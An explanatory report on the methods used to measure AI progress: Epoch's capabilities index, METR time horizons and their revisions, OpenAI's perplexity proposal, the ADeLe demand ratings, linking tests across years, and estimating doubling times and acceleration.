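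The value of a point on a benchmark can vary along the scale and from one use to another. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be nearly all that matters. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

Epoch's index uses an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. The curve's shape, which Epoch chose by convention, determines how many units of capability separate a score of 27% from one of 50%. Lewis notes that when Epoch tried a straight line with cut-off ends, the line fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the curve. Lewis considers this a minor problem because changing the curve would alter the gaps between particular models but leave the broad trend much the same.

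A more serious problem is that Epoch assumes the same curve, shifted or stretched, for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. The benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. They mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. This change in the benchmarks may partly explain why the index sped up in 2024. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic relies on an index of the same kind.

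Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doubts that each added hour represents an equal gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every hour counted equally, the step from one to the other would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suggests instead that the time humans need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. METR's engineers did some of their own maintenance tasks about ten times faster than outsiders did, yet few people would call them ten times as capable. Part of that gap came from the engineers' familiarity with the code, so the gap is weaker evidence for Lewis's point. An earlier critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to rating difficulty by human working time at all.

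Lewis also suspects that METR's choice of tasks contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. The trend steepens around when models have mastered the short tasks and begin to succeed at the long ones. A project requires many steps to go right in a row, so a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing.

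This explanation is plausible, but Lewis concedes that the evidence for it is far from conclusive, since sharper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration in an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another possible explanation, from Lewis, is that WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so the distortion would not appear there.

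Models behind the frontier could help decide between these explanations. If the mix of tasks causes the change of pace, progress in a weaker family of models should also seem to speed up when the family reaches the same score, whatever the year. If new training methods cause it, progress should speed up when the family's developer adopts them.

### Choosing a scale by what it predicts

Scientists measured temperature usefully before they had a proven interval scale. Mercury and alcohol don't expand perfectly evenly, so thermometers filled with them give slightly different readings, and scientists revised their theory and instruments many times before they arrived at a better scale. Lewis thinks AI measurement might follow the same course, though its indicators diverge far more than thermometers did and it has no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points to calibrate them.

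Meanwhile, evaluators could prefer the scale that predicts best. In the three-year example, someone who extrapolated from the first two results, assuming constant progress, would have predicted 96.2% for the third year using accuracy, 88.1% using log-odds and 81.6% using odds. The actual result was closest to the log-odds forecast. The choice of scale would have mattered to anyone preparing for a model with 95% accuracy, because the forecasts put its arrival about two years after the first test on the accuracy scale, three on the log-odds scale and more than ten on the odds scale.

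This method selects the scale that makes past progress look steadiest. An evaluator who chooses a scale this way has assumed that capability grew at a constant rate during the baseline period, and can't use the same data to show that it did. A later break in the trend would still be worth investigating, but its size would be harder to interpret because the models after the break lie in a range of the scale that the baseline didn't cover.

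### What a fitted model can prove

Item response theory offers another defence of equal units. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that an AI model of ability C correctly answers a question of difficulty D is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>D − C</sup>)

If all questions share a unit on a log-odds scale, one more unit of ability adds one unit to the log-odds of success on every question, easy or hard. Evaluators can test this. If a model improves from 50% to 73% on a set of easy questions, it has gained one unit, so it should improve from 10% to 23% on a set of hard questions. If it reaches 40% instead, it has gained 1.8 units on the hard set, so the two sets do not share a unit.

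AI benchmarks generally do not meet this condition, which is why Epoch's index gives each benchmark its own slope. Lewis grants that a carefully selected set of benchmarks might meet it. The scale would then have equal units of success at answering questions, but these might not be equal units of capability.

The psychologist Joel Michell, whose challenge to psychometrics Lewis applies to AI, objects that such models presume the trait is a quantity and so cannot prove it by fitting the data. The algebra of the Rasch model shows the difficulty. If A = e<sup>C</sup> and B = e<sup>D</sup>, the formula becomes

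P = A / (A + B)

Both versions give the same predictions, so any set of answers fits them equally well. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in the first version are 1, 2.7 and 7.4 in the second, the same numbers as the log-odds and odds in the three-year example. Right and wrong answers can't show which version has equal units of ability. An analyst can select the first version by requiring ability and difficulty to combine by subtraction, but this requirement is a choice about the form of the equation.

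Michell has also pointed out that equal units would disappear if the questions became perfect. If every model whose ability exceeded a question's difficulty always answered it correctly, and every model below that difficulty always failed, the results would give the order of the models but not the distances between them. The equal units in ordinary tests must therefore come from the randomness in the answers. Lewis notes that one could reply that this randomness carries information if ability consists of having a certain probability of success.

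### Hours, money and other natural units

Many decisions don't need a scale of general capability. A regulator could ask how many hours of skilled work a model saves in a particular job, or how much more customers will pay for the newer version. Hours and money are ratio scales, so doubling has a clear meaning. For the risk of cyberattacks, Lewis suggests looking at evidence such as incidents, insurance premiums and reported software vulnerabilities.

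Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure things people already care about. But they respond late, and they depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on how good it is.

A familiar unit can also mislead if it measures something other than what the decision is about. For example, an extra hour of time horizon does not mean an hour of labour saved. As time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

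### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The measurement uses the base model, which has learned from a very large body of text but has not yet had further training for particular uses. For each token (a word or piece of a word), testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

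log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

and perplexity itself is e raised to this number. Lower values mean better predictions. The table shows the values Pachocki gave, with the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) calculated from them on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Capability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
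| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Perplexity might outlast ordinary benchmarks because the test text can stay the same while models improve. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-3's time, and that it would make little sense to give today's benchmarks to GPT-2. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private text is also less likely to leak into training data, a reason Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*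 gives for OpenAI's earlier move away from public benchmarks. But the record of perplexity on code can't extend back indefinitely. Pachocki considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Log-perplexity is a ratio scale for prediction error, but Lewis doubts that it is a linear scale for capability. Lewis compares it to vocabulary size in people, where going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a much bigger step in language ability than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

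Pachocki's own account also implies that equal falls in log-perplexity can represent unequal gains in intelligence. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and no one knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remainder. If the floor were 0.3, the same two falls would remove 17% and then 20% of the remainder.

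The values also didn't let anyone predict which abilities would appear, as Pachocki acknowledges. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older online comment, made the same complaint about a standard text-prediction test, where nothing about the scores explained why a model at 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. The capabilities in Pachocki's table are therefore labels added afterwards, and they don't help much in judging how dangerous a model at 0.70 would be.

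Further training can also make a model much more capable without changing the base model's perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Reasoning models appeared during those years. Lewis estimates that time horizon grew by about 30 times as many minutes from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Someone who used only perplexity would have missed most of the progress of that period.

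Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm would lower the ratio only to about 6.5, because the values cover a narrow range. Converting either measure to capability could change the ratio much more.

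The sudden fall may largely reflect delayed work. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. If so, the fall is real, but it would be a mistake to project it forward at the same pace.

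A change in how models divide text into tokens could also have distorted the baseline. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a 1,000-token text is 900, which gives a log-perplexity, or error per token, of 0.90. If a newer method divided the same text into 950 tokens, the figure would rise to 0.95 even if the model predicted the text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the figures could understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration since. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this problem.

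Results may also depend on the choice of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma* that a single perplexity figure usually pools many kinds of language, and they present a benchmark that covers 546 of them. A company could improve its score on code by training on more code, with little gain on other kinds of text. Publishing separate results for several kinds of text would show whether an improvement is general.

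Pachocki's main policy proposal is a limit on the level of perplexity, combined with other measurements. Companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Like other thresholds on a level, this limit could work without equal units if the order of scores matches the order of risk. Companies with different training data and tokens would need a common test to apply it, and even then GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would fall on the same side of most limits. A perplexity limit could cap one source of new capabilities, but developers would also need separate limits on what they add after pretraining.

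## Joining tests from different years into one series

Researchers can measure perplexity on the same text for years, but most AI tests cannot track models for that long. A test can distinguish two models only if its questions are neither too hard nor too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Measuring progress from GPT-2 to o3 therefore requires several tests, with their scores put on one scale.

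Psychometricians call this linking. The tests must have something in common, usually some of the same questions or test-takers. For AI, the shared test-takers are models that have taken both an older test and a newer one.

### A link through one shared model

Suppose AI models A, B, C and D appear in four successive years. A and B take an old test, and B, C and D take a new one. The analyst applies the Rasch model to whole tests, so the log-odds of success equal an AI model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

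| Model | Old test | New test | Ability | Ability if B scores 27% on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | | 0 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| C | | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| D | | 88% | 6 | 5 |

The analyst first sets the old test's difficulty to 0. A scores 50% on it, or log-odds of 0, so A's ability is 0. B scores 88%, or log-odds of 2, so B's ability is 2. On the new test B scores only 12%, or log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty must be 4, since 2 − 4 = −2. C scores 50% on the new test, so C's ability is 4, and D's ability is 6. Ability has risen steadily by two units a year.

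Suppose a few of the new test's questions have leaked and B scores 27% instead of 12%. B's log-odds rise to −1, the new test's estimated difficulty falls to 3, and the estimates for C and D both drop by one unit. Progress seems to halve between B and C and then recover. Every later model is also placed one unit too low, including models that take a third test linked to the new one through D. The gap between C and D stays correct, so someone looking only at recent models would not notice the error.

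Chance alone can cause a sizeable error. If each test has 100 questions, the standard error of B's log-odds is 1/√(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.31, on each test. The estimated difficulty of the new test depends on both results, so its standard error is √2 × 0.31, or about 0.44. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.9, which is wide when a year's progress is 2. Using four shared models with independent errors would halve the standard error, but it would not correct for a leak that had raised all their scores.

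One shared model also cannot show whether the new test separates models more sharply than the old one. If the new test's slope were 2, each unit of ability would add two units to the log-odds. The same scores would then put the new test's difficulty at 3, C at 3 and D at 4, so progress would have halved after B and stayed at the lower rate. Running A on the new test would help little in estimating the slope, because A would get about two questions in 100 right with a slope of 1 and probably none with a slope of 2. The analyst needs several shared models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests.

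### How Epoch's index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α<sub>b</sub> shows how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

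Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To ensure enough overlap, they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. The formula gives the same predictions if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch's public index uses the same method with different units.

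Because the computer estimates all the models' scores and the tests' difficulties together, new results can change old scores. Suppose a fifth model, E, joins the earlier example and scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. E's results imply that the new test's difficulty is 3, while B's imply 4. A least-squares fit to the log-odds gives 3.5. B's score then falls from 2 to 1.75, C's from 4 to 3.5 and D's from 6 to 5.5, although nobody has retested them. If a regulator had set a threshold at 5.8, D would have been above it before E's results were added and below it afterwards.

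Fixing WinoGrande's values prevents the unit from changing arbitrarily between calculations, but it does not prevent these revisions. Anyone calculating a rate of change from such an index should take all the scores from the same edition. A rule that sets a threshold score should also specify the edition or require the regulator to convert the threshold whenever the index changes.

Some revisions are predictable. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most of their data lie where the S-shaped curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think the index somewhat overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty as a result. Results from better models should correct this, but by then someone may have acted on the earlier figures.

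The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The index uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information. Some scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different prompts and tools. The published error bars do not fully capture these problems, because they show how far one model's estimated capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, not how much its score would vary with another selection of benchmarks.

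### Human time as a common ruler

METR places tasks from different collections on one scale according to how long people take to complete them. Its current suite combines 66 very short tasks (SWAA), 157 longer software tasks (HCAST) and five machine learning research problems (RE-Bench). A two-minute task from one collection and a two-hour task from another can be placed on this scale even if no model has an intermediate score on both.

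The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to *METR Time Horizons*. As METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its own method, it then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% time horizon is

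h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

If the 50% horizon h is two hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, or a tenth as long. Claude Opus 4.5 showed roughly this ratio on the original tasks. Tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones get less weight, so that no single family dominates the result.

METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model leaves the old horizons unchanged, which is an advantage over Epoch's index. However, METR also tried a single slope for all models, and this version best predicted results on unseen task families. If METR adopted it, a new model could change the shared slope and therefore the old horizons.

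The task lengths used to measure AI time horizons are imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid human timings for them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample.

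*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how such errors would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR does not do, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. But an error that depends on task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

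Even a perfect measurement of how long a task takes humans may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty for AI rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen data better than METR's approach.

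*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that increase was in the flat part of the curve, so the models may have improved less in those 21 months than the tenfold growth suggests.

### How METR's values have changed

METR calculated its original time horizons, published in March 2025, from 170 tasks. In January 2026 it changed its tasks and software for Time Horizon 1.1, removing 15 tasks, revising 53 and adding 73. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

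Claude Opus 4.5 has had four different values:

| Version | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks and software | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) | 110 to 1,268 |
| Original tasks, new software | 270 minutes | 106 to 1,258 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |
| Later value quoted by Lewis | 293 minutes | |

All four values are for the same model and lie well inside the confidence interval, which the extra long tasks narrowed considerably. The last figure, 293 minutes, probably reflects METR's March correction to its statistical method, because Lewis quotes it alongside a value for Opus 4.6 that METR calculated after that correction.

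The January revision also raised o3's horizon by 29% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%, so no single factor converts the old series into the new one. METR's comparison lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 only under the old version, at 122 minutes. An analyst who converted that figure using GPT-5's change would raise it by 55%, to about 189 minutes. Using the change for the November 2023 GPT-4 would instead lower it by 57%, to about 52 minutes.

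METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For its longest trend, METR combined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new values for later models. This assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons under the new version. But the horizons of the two GPT-4 models, the oldest that METR measured both ways, fell sharply. If GPT-3.5's horizon would also have fallen, the combined series understates the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

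In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds on most of the available tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

METR's accompanying analysis shows that the tasks only loosely constrained the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, and Lee gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and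 METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve assigns a very low probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes flatten it, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. A successor that differed from Opus 4.6 only in avoiding those mistakes would appear to be worse. The 80% horizon correctly rose, almost doubling. METR found a fall this large in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite. Still, an indicator that can fall when performance improves is a poor basis for a rule about pace, because such a rule would apply to the newest models.

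The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. On 20 November 2026, METR published an extended set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

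Longer tasks help show where a strong model starts to fail, but their human times are harder to check. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, and some will give up. If experts estimated double the true time for the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be, while GPT-4's would hardly change. This would have the same effect as the error in the link between the two tests. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a graph of human time against difficulty for AI alongside the horizons, especially when a suite gains longer tasks. Readers could then see whether an extra hour of human time adds as much difficulty for AI among the new, longer tasks as they had assumed.

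### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a framework by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, rates every test question on 18 scales instead of relying on shared models or human completion times. The scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and knowledge of particular fields. Level 0 means the question doesn't need the ability, and written descriptions and examples define the levels up to 5. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text between documents is level 0 and predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3. For most fields of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

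Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated the demands of each question, and the researchers checked a subset of the ratings against human ones. To score a model on logical reasoning, they take the questions where no other demand is rated higher than logical reasoning, then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. A score of 4 means the model should succeed about half the time on questions rated 4 for logical reasoning and no higher on any other scale.

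The ratings describe the questions, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's score. In the earlier example, adding E's results would not have changed the scores of B, C and D. A new benchmark can also be added to the series even if no model has taken both it and an earlier benchmark, as long as someone rates its questions in the same way.

ADeLe therefore depends on consistent ratings. If a newer language model gave new questions lower ratings than its predecessor would have, a question that would once have counted as level 4 might count as level 3, and models would appear to have lost ability. Evaluators could check for this by having the newer model rate some of the old questions again.

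The fixed scales also have limits at the top, because no question in the first version is rated above 5. The trend among the best of the 21 language models scored so far has passed 5 on every group of scales, so scores above 5 are extrapolated from questions that are mostly easy for those models. Adding levels would require new descriptions and harder questions. Most of the scales are also ordinal, like the OECD's, but on the scale for the amount of work a question requires, each step above the lowest levels represents a tenfold increase in human time.

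The scoring method can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a model scores 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, and a question demands level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second. The model will probably fail because it does not know enough natural science. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal sciences and leaves the question out when calculating the natural sciences score.

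### One number for many skills

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both give each model a single number. This works well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability has more than one dimension, and they tested how much accuracy is lost by this simplification. Their predictions explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

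The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of essentially the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation. One is close to general capability. Burnham calls the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

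Specialised models can distort a link. In the earlier example, leaked questions raised B's score on the new test from 12% to 27%. B's score would also be inflated if B were unusually good at coding and the new test contained more coding than the old one. The new test would then look easier than it is, and C and D would receive scores that were too low. Using five shared models from B's developer would not help much if they were all unusually good at coding.

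Ho and colleagues also found that their index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their conversion formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own values. This is evidence that both measures reflect more than the peculiarities of their tests. It is weaker evidence that they measure change correctly, because any two measures that rise over the years will be strongly correlated, even if one rises steadily and the other in jumps.

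The single number is most misleading when progress moves to a skill that older tests did not cover. Suppose an old test measures question answering and a new test measures performance on long tasks that require software tools. Both tests include a score for the Year 2 model.

| Model | Question answering | Long tasks with tools | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
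| Year 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Year 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The linked series rises by two units every year, but neither skill improved steadily. Progress in question answering slowed and then stopped, while progress on long tasks began only after Year 2. Someone who extrapolated the series would expect both skills to improve by two units in Year 5.

Giving the Year 1 model the new test would reveal the problem, because it would do as well as the Year 2 model even though the series puts them two units apart. This check only works if the old model is still available and can use the new test's tools. Several of the models METR left out in January failed one or both of these conditions. Another check is to give the Year 3 model the old test. If the linked series were right, the model would miss about 2 questions in 100, but it would actually miss about 5. Scores on the old test are by then so close to the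 ceiling that chance could easily hide the difference.

Ho and colleagues suggest developing a version of their method with several dimensions. ADeLe already has 18, but its first version covers only text questions that models answer without tools, so it has no scale for the second skill in the example. If evaluators added one, the record of that skill would have to begin with the first models that took the new test, unless someone could still run the earlier models. The same difficulty arises with open-ended work, where METR's November update found models weaker than at coding. If evaluators merge the results for coding and open-ended work into one series, a faster rise could come from either, so they should also publish the two sets of results separately.

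## Estimating the rate and detecting a change of pace

Analysts usually estimate how fast an indicator is rising by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting a straight line. The method of least squares chooses the line with the smallest total squared error. If t is the release date and y the score, the slope of the line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. For an index such as Epoch's, the slope is in points per year. Time horizons tend to multiply over time, so analysts fit the line to their logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time in years.

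Rounded figures that Lee gives for four models are enough to show the calculation.

| Model | Months after March 2023 | 50% time horizon | Base-2 logarithm of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | 21 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

The slope is 0.207 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 4.8 months. The line predicts 65 minutes for o1 and about 8 hours for Opus 4.6. The actual value is lower for o1 and higher for Opus 4.6, as would happen if growth had sped up, but four models are too few to establish that. Without GPT-4, the doubling time falls to 3.4 months.

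Models at either end of the record affect the slope most, because the formula weights each score by how far its date lies from the average date. The newest model is always at one end, and its score is often the least certain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. Those values would give doubling times of 5.1 and 4.5 months with all four models, but 3.9 and 2.9 months without GPT-4. A shorter window makes the estimate more current but also more sensitive to a single uncertain score.

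Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to calculate time horizons, so its method does not build in the exponential growth. However, they also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The best models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, so doubling times may exaggerate the pace of those years and understate any later acceleration.

### Three doubling times from one table

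When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column converts the new estimates into growth per year.

| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
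| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

These differences matter a great deal for planning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in this edition. Two years of growth at the three new rates would take that to about 70, 255 or 1,600 hours. At 40 hours a week, this is a bit under two, about six or 40 weeks of skilled work.

The confidence interval for models since 2023 excludes both of the other new estimates. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, the families of similar tasks and the models' attempts. These intervals show how much the doubling time might vary with a different set of tasks, but not with a different starting date. METR gave no interval for its fastest estimate.

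A long window averages out errors in individual scores, but its slope describes the present only if the pace has stayed the same. METR had suspected for some time that the pace had changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of its original paper, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated since 2024.

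An acceleration ratio needs a baseline that ends where the recent period begins. Dividing the longest doubling time by the shortest gives 2.2, but this is not an acceleration ratio, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If horizons double 1.5 times a year for five years and then four times a year for two, a line fitted to evenly spaced readings from all seven years has a slope of about 2.0 doublings a year. The recent pace is twice that average but 2.7 times the earlier pace.

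Analysts can also mislead themselves by choosing the starting date after looking at the graph, because even a series with a constant pace contains stretches that happen to be steep. A rule about pace should fix in advance the two periods it compares, or use a test that accounts for the starting date having been chosen from the data.

Others who report the result can also leave out the starting date. Newsroom America describes METR's original graph as showing a doubling every four months, but the original estimate was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this finding is evidence against a slowdown on tasks that evaluators can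 check automatically, but it does not show that the doubling time has become shorter.

### Which models go into the line

METR and Epoch have usually fitted their trends to record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier release. Of the 14 models that METR measured again in January, 11 had set records. Using record-setting models suits questions about the most capable systems available and keeps small, cheap models from lowering the average.

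However, a record score depends partly on luck, as it does when a developer reports only its best-scoring version, and the effect of luck grows with the number of models. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score among five equally capable models will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the highest among 20 will be 3.7 points too high. More frequent releases would therefore raise the record even if no model improved.

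A series of record scores also doesn't show a stall while it is happening. If no model beats the record for nine months, the series gains no new points and its slope doesn't change. Carrying the best score forward each day would show the flat stretch.

Epoch AI checked its April 2026 study of acceleration by preparing the data in four ways, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. The first used record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the best score forward each day. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

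All four used publicly known models. Including companies' unreleased models can change the result. According to Infobae, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the company's own documentation for an earlier model, because METR added newer unreleased models.

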